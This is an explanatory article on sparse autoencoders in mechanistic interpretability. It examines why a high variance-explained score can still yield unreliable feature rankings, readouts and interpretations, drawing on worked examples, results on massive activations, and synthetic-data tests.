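# Does good fit select good decompositions? Goodness of fit and the accuracy of derived quantities in interpretability

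## Fit scores, derived quantities and why they can disagree

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. When a language model processes a text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. The list carries the information, but a single entry rarely means anything on its own. Researchers who studied neurons one at a time kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things, according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025).

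The usual remedy is to decompose the activations, which means describing them as a combination of simpler parts that a person can study one by one. Researchers also decompose weights and functions, such as a single layer's map from input to output. The method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for instance, splits a network into vectors in its weight space. Sharkey and colleagues treat decomposition as the first step of reverse engineering, after which a researcher forms a hypothesis about what each part does and tests it.

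Any set of activations can be decomposed in many ways, and researchers mostly choose a decomposition by fit, meaning how closely its parts add up to the original. They then use results they derive from it, such as a list of the most important parts or a sentence about what the model represents. A decomposition that fits well sometimes gets these right, but not always. For one simple class of uses, a short calculation shows how much fit is enough.

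### Sparse autoencoders

The most common decomposition of activations comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions out of many. Interpretability groups took up SAEs for language models in 2023. An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector x and computes one number for each learned unit, or latent:

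f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by that latent's number and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero, so only a few directions enter the sum. The difference x − x̂ is the residual. (The "residual stream" of a transformer is a different thing, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Many SAEs decompose it.)

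A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers who use SAEs hope that latents match features, but using the two words interchangeably causes much of the trouble.

Dictionaries usually hold many more directions than the activation vector has entries. This is because of the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives them slightly overlapping directions and few of them occur at once. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, with 16, 32 or 64 latents active at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a much larger dictionary of 16 million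 latents on activations from GPT-4.

The average number of latents active on one input goes by the name L0. Without some limit on L0 the exercise would be pointless, since 768 independent directions can rebuild any vector of 768 entries exactly. Training therefore minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

Here S(f) is a penalty on using many latents and λ sets its weight. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe sparsity and accurate reconstruction as in tension, because with the training method and dictionary size fixed, fewer active latents usually means worse reconstruction. The main SAE variants differ in how they keep L0 low.

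- L1 SAEs, the original recipe, penalise the sum of the latents' activations. This is easy to train, but it also shrinks the activations of latents that ought to be on, which harms the reconstruction.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. They need no penalty, but every input gets the same k, however simple or complicated it is.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so that one input may use a single latent and another more than 80.
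- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold and penalise the number of active latents directly. The researcher has to search for the λ that produces the L0 they want.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, then a longer run of latents must do so, and so on up to the whole dictionary.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Matryoshka design to reduce three problems caused by the pressure for sparsity. In feature splitting, a large SAE can drop a general latent for punctuation marks and learn separate ones for commas, periods and question marks. In feature absorption, it keeps a general latent but with exceptions, for example one that fires on every female name except "Lily", because "Lily" has its own latent.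 In feature composition, it fuses two independent features, such as "red" and "triangle", into one latent for red triangles. All three lower L0, the number of latents active per input, and leave the reconstruction about as good as before. Bussmann and colleagues accepted a slightly worse reconstruction to reduce these problems.

### Variance explained

The standard fit score compares the squared size of the residual with the variation that was there to explain:

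variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is an average over inputs and x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a decomposition that returns the mean on every input scores 0. Papers report this score in different forms. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with known features, reports it as R². *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports one minus the score, the fraction of variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues report a similar ratio as a normalised mean squared error.

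Few people in the field treat this score as the goal. Gao and colleagues say that better reconstruction at a given sparsity is not the purpose of autoencoders, and they give a limiting case: an infinitely wide dictionary with exactly one latent active on each input. It can contain a direction for every possible activation, so it reconstructs perfectly with the lowest possible L0, but nobody would learn anything from such a list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient".

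Researchers still use fit because they don't know the true features of a language model and so can't check a dictionary against them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the benchmarks that researchers use alongside fit and tracked their scores as several SAEs were trained. None of the benchmarks distinguished the SAEs as clearly and consistently as reconstruction error did. The benchmarks are closer to what researchers care about, but their scores are noisier.

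### Derived quantities

A derived quantity is anything a researcher computes from a decomposition and then uses. The simplest is a readout, a number taken from the reconstruction or from a few latents to detect something. To test readouts, Karvonen and colleagues find the latents whose average activation differs most between, for example, positive and negative reviews, and train a small classifier on those latents alone.

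A ranking orders latents by how much the model depends on them. Delisle and Tan compute it by ablation, setting one latent to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Researchers often look only at the top of the ranking, so an error there matters more than an equal error further down.

An edit alters some latents to change what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues test edits with pairs of cities. They copy selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", put the altered activation back into the model and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan. The edit should not affect other facts, so the model should still answer that Parisians speak French.

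A causal path is a chain of influence from one latent to another and on to the output, which a researcher offers as an explanation of how the model produced an answer. A verbal claim is a sentence about what a latent or an activation represents. These sentences now often come from a language model, which reads passages on which the latent fires and proposes a label. A judge model then uses the label to predict which new passages will make the latent fire.

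The formula for variance explained contains none of these five things.

### A two-number example

Suppose a model's activations consist of two uncorrelated numbers, a and b, with variances 99 and 1, so the total variance is 100. A researcher has two candidate decompositions.

Decomposition A reproduces a perfectly and replaces b with its mean. It loses 1 unit out of 100, so it explains 99% of the variance.

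Decomposition B reproduces b perfectly and loses 5% of the variance of a. The loss is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 units, so B explains 95.05% of the total variance.

A fits much better, with about a fifth of B's error. But anyone who needs b must use B, because A contains no information about b. If b is the model's representation of whether a statement is false, A is useless as a lie detector, even though it explains 99% of the variance.

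In general, as Delisle and Tan point out, the fraction of variance unexplained is an average over directions, weighted by their variance. In the example it equals 0.99 times the unexplained share of a, plus 0.01 times the unexplained share of b, so losing all of b raises the unexplained fraction by only 0.01. Training on squared error uses the same weights, so an SAE with room for only one direction would keep a and become decomposition A. Variances of 99 and 1 are realistic, since Delisle and Tan measured models in which a single direction held up to 99.9% of the variance.

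### How much fit a linear readout needs

For the simplest readouts, good fit does guarantee a small error, and a researcher can work out in advance how good the fit must be. Let the readout be q = w·x, a sum of the entries of the activation x with weights w. The decomposition gives q̂ = w·x̂, so the error is w·r, where r = x − x̂ is the residual.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the product of two vectors by their lengths:

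(w·r)² ≤ ‖w‖² ‖r‖²

Averaging over inputs turns the last term into E‖r‖², the total squared error of the reconstruction. By the definition of variance explained, this equals U × tr(Σ). U is the variance unexplained, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and its trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all entries. The readout's own variance is wᵀΣw. Dividing by it gives the relative squared error of the readout:

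E(q − q̂)² / Var(q) ≤ U × ‖w‖² tr(Σ) / (wᵀΣw)

We call the last factor the amplification factor. It is the total variance divided by the variance along the direction of w, and it is never below 1. Because it does not depend on the decomposition, a researcher who knows which readout they want can compute it before training anything.

In the example, the amplification factor is 100/99, or about 1.01, for reading off a and 100/1 = 100 for reading off b. Suppose the researcher accepts a relative error of 5%. Explaining 95.05% of the variance, which is B's score, is enough to guarantee this for a, but the guarantee for b needs 99.95%. The following table compares the bound with the actual errors and adds the sum a + b as a third readout.

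| Readout | Amplification factor | A: bound | A: actual error | B: bound | B: actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.01 | 1.01% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| b | 100 | 100% | 100% | 495% | 0% |
| a + b | 2 | 2% | 1% | 9.9% | 4.95% |

For the readouts a and a + b, the better-fitting decomposition also gives the smaller error. For a readout a + t·b, A's squared error is t² and B's is 4.95, so B is more accurate only when |t| exceeds about 2.2. Fit is therefore a decent guide here for readouts that roughly follow the variance, but a bad one for readouts that emphasise a low-variance component.

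The table also shows that the bound can be very loose. For b under decomposition B, it allows an error of 495% when the actual error is zero. (A bound above 100% is no help, since always guessing the mean gives an error of exactly 100%.) The looseness comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which is exact only if the residual points along the readout direction w on every input. In B, the whole error falls on a, so it does not affect a readout of b. If the error is spread evenly over 768 directions, any one readout picks up 1/768 of it, and the bound is 768 times too large.

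A large amplification factor is therefore a reason to measure the readout's error directly, but it does not show that the readout is wrong. Large factors are also ordinary. Even if all 768 directions had the same variance, every readout would have a factor of 768, and a decomposition could lose seven directions completely and still explain 99% of the variance. The fit score sums the error over all directions, so it cannot show whether a real SAE's error falls on something that matters.

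### Three ways of coming apart

In the two-number example, the score weights directions differently from the use. The score weights them by variance, while the use weights them by what the researcher wants to know, or by how the model's later layers respond, which may be strongly even to a direction that hardly varies. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason to look beyond reconstruction error, because an autoencoder that leaves some error may have missed the features that matter most for the model's behaviour. This kind of disagreement shrinks as fit improves. At 100% variance explained, the bound is zero and every linear readout from the reconstruction is exact.

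Perfect fit cannot select a decomposition when several fit equally well. Suppose the signal is the vector (1, 0). One latent pointing in that direction reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with activation 0.625, because their second components cancel. In a TopK SAE that allows two active latents, reconstruction error does not distinguish these solutions, since it is zero for both, and Delisle and Tan show that there are infinitely many more. An L1 penalty does distinguish them, because the pair's activations add up to 1.25 and the single latent's activation is 1. Ranking latents by ablation gives different results for the two solutions. Removing the single latent leaves nothing, while removing the first of the pair leaves (0.5, −0.375), which contains a component absent from the original signal.

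Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their framework covers SAEs, transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which decompose several layers or models jointly. They assume the most favourable case, in which activations are sparse sums of fixed feature directions, and approximate the loss in a way that holds when features are rare. This approximate loss is zero exactly when the encoder and decoder together map each feature, presented alone, to its correct target. If latents outnumber features, many dictionaries satisfy this condition, and some of them contain none of the true features. Tang and colleagues give an example with four known features in which the loss is close to zero but none of the learned directions match the true ones.

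It is less clear how far this applies to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs trained on language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, which is the opposite of the theorem's condition. The theorem does show that we can't infer from low loss alone that an SAE has found the correct features. Scores that subtract a complexity penalty from fit, such as AIC, BIC and description length, can break some ties between decompositions that fit equally well, but the simpler description need not be the true one. For example, the latent for red triangles gives a sparser description even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

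Other scores check outputs when the intended use depends on mechanism or meaning. In modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, a person would add the two numbers and subtract twelve if necessary. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do such sums with a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, which researchers understood only afterwards. An ordinary program for modular addition would match all the network's correct answers and get a perfect score, even though it works differently from the network. A researcher who used the program to predict what happens when one part of the network fails would therefore get it wrong.

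Verbal explanations have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word stop" scored well under an established automatic method because it covers every case in which the feature fires. It also covers many cases in which the feature doesn't fire, but the method gave these little weight.

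## Activations with one dominant direction: hidden error and unstable feature rankings

In the two-number example, one number held 99% of the variance. Real activations often look like this because of massive activations, which are values far larger than the rest. They occur in a few entries of the activation vector and on a few tokens, commonly including the first token of a text. According to earlier studies summarised by Delisle and Tan, early feed-forward layers produce these values. The tokens that carry them become attention sinks, which draw attention from other tokens largely regardless of what the text is about.

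Variance depends on squared deviations, so a few such tokens can outweigh all the others. The direction in which a set of activations varies most is its first principal component, or PC1. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two each of Llama and Gemma, and Qwen-2.5-7B. The effect comes from training. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share rises from 5% at the input to 93% a few layers later, but in untrained copies it stays near 4 or 5% throughout.

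The model's predictions depend on PC1, although PC1 may contain little information about the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2's PC1 value with its overall average, the model's cross-entropy (the average penalty for poor next-token predictions) rose from 3.93 to 4.73. When they used the average for each token position instead, it stayed at 3.93. GPT-2 therefore uses almost no information from PC1 beyond the token's position. Qwen uses more, since position averages still raised its cross-entropy from 2.58 to 4.44.

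### The error outside PC1

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance". To see how much of it an SAE misses, split the residual r into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of r. The variance of the activations splits in the same way, with a share w1 along PC1 and a share 1 − w1 outside it. Writing FVU for the fraction of variance unexplained, and dividing each part of the error by its own part of the variance, gives

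FVU_total = w1 · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1) · FVU_content

The SAEs in the study rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, and less than 0.3% of their squared error lies along it. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w1)

Multiplying the reported error by this ratio, the dominance factor, gives approximately the error on everything except PC1. Delisle and Tan found the approximation accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models they checked.

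For Qwen-2.5-7B, w1 is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance, but the missing 0.037% is 33.0% of the content variance. For GPT-2, w1 is 0.970 and the factor is 33. On the test text where Delisle and Tan measured the errors, w1 was 0.9685 and the factor was 31.7, so the unexplained 0.44% of the total variance was 14.1% of the content variance.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Content variance explained | Dominance factor |
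|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 85.9% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 74.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 99.14% | 77.4% | 26.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 95.33% | 79.2% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 93.33% | 78.3% | 3.3 |

Qwen has the best score in the third column and the worst in the fourth. Comparing SAEs across models, or across layers of one model, by total variance explained therefore mostly compares how dominant PC1 is. (In terms of the amplification factor, every readout outside PC1 has a factor of at least 890 in Qwen, so a score of 99.96% can't guarantee a relative error below 33%.)

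Total error can still correctly rank two SAEs compared on the same activations. Both have the same w1, so as long as both rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, the one with the lower total error also has the lower content error. The score still greatly overstates how well each SAE rebuilds the content.

That order can fail when one SAE is less exact along PC1. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen activations that they had whitened, or rescaled to make the variance more even across directions. The whitened SAE's total error was 2.4 times the standard SAE's, but its content error was 39% lower. Anyone who chose by variance explained would have rejected the whitened SAE, even though Qwen also predicted text better with its reconstructions. In GPT-2, whitening lowered the content error by less than 2% and made predictions slightly worse.

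The Qwen SAE leaves a third of the content unexplained, but it still explains more than principal component analysis, the standard method without learned latents. That method leaves 47% unexplained even when it can pick the best 64 components for each token. The problem is that a reader who sees "99.96%" would not guess that a third is missing.

Published SAEs suffer less from this because many research groups normalise the activations or leave out extreme tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, content error is 10.9 times total error on the raw activations but only 1.03 times on the normalised activations that the SAEs receive. The typical ratio is also close to 1 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two large public collections, but it is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope, it is about 99 on all tokens and about 1.03 at the early and middle layers when the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations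 are excluded. A reported score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it covers and how the activations were scaled.

### Many exact ways to rebuild PC1

An SAE can reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly using an arbitrary set of latents. As in the earlier example of the signal (1, 0), TopK allows several latents to represent the signal in place of one if their components in other directions cancel. Here the latents can lie much further from the signal than in that example.

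Suppose a token's component along PC1 is 1,000. Two latents can reconstruct it exactly even if each points about 72 degrees away from PC1, on opposite sides. Each needs an activation of about 1,581, which contributes 500 along PC1 and 1,500 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts cancel. Rotating the pair around PC1 gives another exact solution with different latents.

The solution an SAE reaches depends on its random starting weights. Delisle and Tan call the latents that together cover PC1 "tiles". They identify tiles by alignment, the squared cosine between a latent's direction and PC1. Tiles have intermediate alignment, starting at 0.01 or 0.03 depending on the model. Each SAE contains 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them have a match in another run. Latents with very low alignment recur at the ordinary rate. Five of the ten dictionaries also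 contain one or two latents that point almost straight along PC1, and these recur in every run.

Ablating a tile causes an error mostly unrelated to what the tile represents. In the example, setting one of the two latents to zero causes an error of 500 along PC1 and 1,500 perpendicular to it, or 1,581 in total. Removing both latents would cause an error of only 1,000, because their perpendicular components cancel.

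Delisle and Tan tested this on real SAEs. For each of the 50 latents whose ablation did the most damage, they removed only the part of its contribution orthogonal to PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 unchanged. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole latent in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the damage from removing one of these latents therefore comes from breaking the cancellation. However, the latents that reconstruct PC1 can be very important for that role as a group. When Delisle and Tan removed a cluster of 141 PC1-aligned latents from the Qwen SAE at once, most of the damage came from losing PC1 itself.

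### Unstable rankings

Researchers use ablation rankings to decide which latents to study, for instance when they trace a circuit. Delisle and Tan tested whether the top-ranked latents are the most reliable, as one would expect because the model depends on them most. They trained the same SAE several times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights.

They used up to five seeds per model. Each TopK SAE had k = 64 and four times as many latents as activation dimensions, and was trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. They ranked the latents by ablation and counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent from another run.

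In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, whereas about 27 would be expected to lack one among 50 latents picked at random from the same dictionary. Across GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-160M, 1.4B and 6.9B, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 lacked a match, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

The problem is concentrated at the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 latents recur, compared with 46% of the top 150, 60% of the top 300 and 47% of the whole dictionary. Across all latents, importance and recurrence have a weak positive correlation, so a check on the full ranking would look reassuring even though the top latents, which are the ones researchers read, recur least.

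The choice of ablation also affects how stable the ranking is. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activation with another positive value from its normal range instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred, with no change to the SAE. The figure was only 52% in Qwen and 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-2, just leaving the first token of each text out of the ranking raised recurrence from 5.5% to 70%. Much of GPT-2's instability therefore comes from how the ranking treats a few unusual tokens, but this doesn't explain all of the instability in the other models.

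Edits using the unstable latents also worked poorly. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five of the top 50 latents from a sentence with a different subject. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. After they removed PC1-aligned latents, it rose to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen. Pythia-160M stayed at 0%, so a more reproducible ranking does not guarantee that an edit will work.

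### Repairs at nearly equal fit

If the cause is that TopK doesn't restrict the size of activations, a penalty on size should help. An L1 penalty is lower for one aligned latent than for a cancelling pair (in the example, the total activation is 1,000 against about 3,162). Delisle and Tan prove that this holds in general for exact reconstructions with unit-length latents.

They added such a penalty to GPT-2 SAEs and kept the other settings the same. At a weight of 0.3, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 went from 64.00 to 63.47 and unexplained content variance from 13.94% to 13.87%. The two groups of SAEs have almost the same fit and sparsity, but only the group trained with the penalty gives a ranking that recurs.

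With the penalty, the number of latents with intermediate alignment rose from about 65 to about 1,300, so the SAEs did not simply switch to one latent along PC1. These latents still filled 73% of the top 50, but different runs now mostly learned the same ones. The penalty's weight also needs tuning. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with a different training setup, the same weight made the SAE collapse, with almost no latents active and nearly all the content variance lost.

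Older L1 SAEs have this penalty on activation size built in, and 95–100% of their top 50 features recurred in each of the eight models tested. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs lack the penalty, and all three showed the problem where PC1 was dominant. Researchers moved to these newer types partly because they reconstruct better at a given L0.

A second remedy, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, removes PC1 before training, trains the SAE to reconstruct the remainder, and adds the exact PC1 component back afterwards. Bypass also lowers the content error, by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models, because the SAE no longer uses latents on PC1. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions with some PC1 alignment. Bypass also reduces the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44% when the reconstruction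 is spliced into the model.

For an existing SAE, it is enough to rank only the latents with an alignment below 0.01. This excludes less than 4% of the latents and does not change the reconstruction, so every fit score stays the same.

| Model | Whole dictionary shared | Top 50, standard | Top 50, aligned latents dropped | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
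| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In one experiment, choosing the SAE with the better fit would have meant choosing the less reproducible ranking. Delisle and Tan initialized a GPT-2 SAE with one latent pointing along PC1. The typical number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and sharing among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%, but the fit got worse, with unexplained content variance rising from 14.9% to 16.5%.

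None of this applies where PC1 is less dominant. In the two Gemma models, PC1 holds 70–78% of the variance, and the top latents recur more often than the rest. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, it holds only 11%, and 96% of the top 50 latents recur without any remedy. Bypass also barely changes recurrence across the whole dictionary. With or without it, 44–68% of all latents have a match in another run.

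Recurrence across runs does not prove that a latent matches a feature. A penalty can lead every run to the same solution because it has the lowest penalty, whether or not the model represents anything that way.

### Disagreement without massive activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had already found widespread disagreement between runs. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

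Of the 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, compared with 30% of the 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs did not remove the differences. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap between runs fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. As in the later study, L1 SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs.

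Some of the latents that fail to recur capture real patterns. In one run, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its firing well from that description. Its closest match in the second run responded to fragments of words. A researcher with only the second SAE would have missed the country-name pattern and could not have detected the omission from the fit score. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 runs, content variance unexplained was 13.94% with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points across five seeds, even though fewer than half of the latents recurred.

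Disagreement between runs also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps fixed. Reconstruction, which they judged by how well the model still predicted text, came close to the 500-million-token level early, with only a modest gap at 5 million. The latents took much longer to settle. By the same strict standard that Paulo and Belrose used, these shares of latents in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B matched the large-data version:

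| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

More latents matched under a looser standard, which required only that the encoder and decoder pick the same partner. At 5 million tokens, 67% of latents in the BatchTopK SAE already met this standard, but the directions were often far apart. For example, Ghosh and colleagues describe a latent from a small-data ReLU SAE that fired on words about cancer and medical research, while its partner in the large-data SAE fired on mathematical expressions and code.

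Massive activations are unlikely to explain these numbers, because Ghosh and colleagues removed the special first token and filtered out activations with extreme norms. A theorem in their paper helps explain why good reconstruction doesn't determine which latents an SAE learns. It gives conditions under which SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same latents. TopK's treatment of PC1 violates this condition, because exact solutions can have entirely different latents. These solutions have the same loss on any data, so training on more data doesn't favor one over another.

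### A good reconstruction and a partial interpretation

Even a reconstruction with little hidden error can mislead a researcher who interprets only some of its latents. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 on a simple task. The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the activations at the last word of such sentences. He looked for latents that fire strongly when a name is the right answer and weakly when that name is the one that appears twice, and found at least one for each of the 16 names in the data. The usual reading would be that these latents represent who receives the object.

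On 500 new sentences, the full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance. The fifteen most name-selective latents alone explained 30.7%, while the ten latents with the largest activations on each sentence explained 84%. The 99.7% therefore measures the fit of the whole set of latents, most of which nobody had interpreted, and is weak evidence about the fifteen name-selective ones.

The 30.7% figure doesn't measure how much the fifteen latents matter to the model, since variance is no better a measure of importance here than it was for PC1. Ablation gives more direct evidence, and it shows that the latents contribute to the answer but that the model can mostly do without them. Removing one name latent lowered the model's preference for that name by about 0.7 logits (the raw scores behind its predictions) and hardly affected other names. With all fifteen removed, the model still chose correctly on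 98.4% of sentences, and its average preference for the right name fell only from 3.71 to 3.33.

The experiment gave the SAE only 2,000 sentences built from 16 names, seven places and seven objects, which makes 99.7% easier to reach than it would be on ordinary text. Among ten name latents, the more selective ones tended to have less effect when removed, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten latents, this pattern could be chance, but ranking them by selectivity would still put the latent for "Sid" first, even though removing it had about a third of the effect of removing the one for "Jane".

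## Synthetic data with known features: good reconstruction, poor recovery

Delisle and Tan could not check their unstable latents against GPT-2's true features, and Munigety could not check his name latents, because nobody has a list of those features. Researchers who construct their own data know its true features. They choose a set of feature directions, decide which features are active on each input, and add up the active directions to get an activation vector. They then train an SAE on the vectors alone and compare its latents with the original directions. This is the most direct test of recovery, but the result holds only for the kind of data they constructed.

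### Width and sparsity set to the true values

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests a reasonable argument for judging an SAE by its fit. If only a few latents can be active at once, a latent that points the wrong way should visibly harm the reconstruction, so a good fit at low L0 should mean that the directions are right.

The synthetic data had 3,200 feature directions, drawn at random in a space of 100 dimensions. Each feature was active with a small probability, independently of the others, and had a coefficient of around 1 when active. On average, 20 features were active on each input. The ratio of 32 features per dimension is closer to the ratio of latents to dimensions in SAEs for language models than the ratio of about two that earlier synthetic studies typically used.

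The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the two settings a researcher normally has to guess were both correct. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. This threshold is far above chance, since in 100 dimensions the nearest of 3,200 random directions to a given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it.

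The experiment had two versions. In the first, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the second, a few features were common and most were rare, as they seem to be in language models.

| Feature frequencies | Variance explained | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Recovered by TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 67% (the three types other than TopK) | almost none | 99.9% |
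| Long-tailed | about 71% | 7–9% | 43% |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200. A researcher who saw only the 67% figure would not have known that recovery was so poor.

TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its fixed limit of 20 latents per input allows fewer alternative solutions. TopK's success is a little surprising because BatchTopK should suit the data better. The number of active features varies from input to input, usually between about 16 and 24, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adjust the number of latents it uses to match.

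A score of 67% could be seen as a warning here, because the data contain no noise and the true features with the right coefficients would explain 100%. But a researcher working on a real model doesn't know the best possible score, and an SAE may fall well short of 100% even with the right directions, because its encoder has to detect the active features in a single step. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so twenty active features add noise of about 0.45 (0.1 × √20) to the reading of any other feature. An active feature has a reading of about 1, but so many features are inactive that around 40 of them would have readings above 1 by chance.

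The same overlaps help explain how wrong directions can fit fairly well. The nearest of 3,200 random directions accounts for about 12% (0.35²) of the squared length of any given vector, and the SAE can combine about twenty directions that suit the input. Korznikov and colleagues, who tested SAEs with directions frozen at random values on language models, suspect that something similar happens there.

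### Why frequent features dominate the loss

In the long-tailed version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common. Matryoshka SAEs found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent.

This happens because squared error gives little weight to rare features. The features are independent, so their variances add up, and a rare feature's variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active. A feature that is active on one input in 20 therefore contributes about a thousand times as much variance as one that is active on one input in 20,000. The distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most frequent 10% of features carry about 62% of the variance. The rarer half carry less than 1%, so an SAE could miss all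 of them and lose less than one percentage point of variance explained. Training also provides few examples of a feature that is active on only three inputs in a million.

This is the same problem as in the two-number example, except that here a feature has low variance because it is rare. Anyone trying to detect something unusual would be looking for the features that have little effect on the loss.

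Differences in frequency can't explain the failure with equal frequencies, where every feature had the same weight. The three SAEs that failed there left a third of the variance unexplained, so they hadn't reached one of the tied perfect solutions described by the theorem of Tang and colleagues. More likely, training settled on a mediocre solution that it couldn't improve. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mathematicians have long known that sparse dictionary learning is computationally hard, and that without further conditions the data may not determine a unique dictionary.

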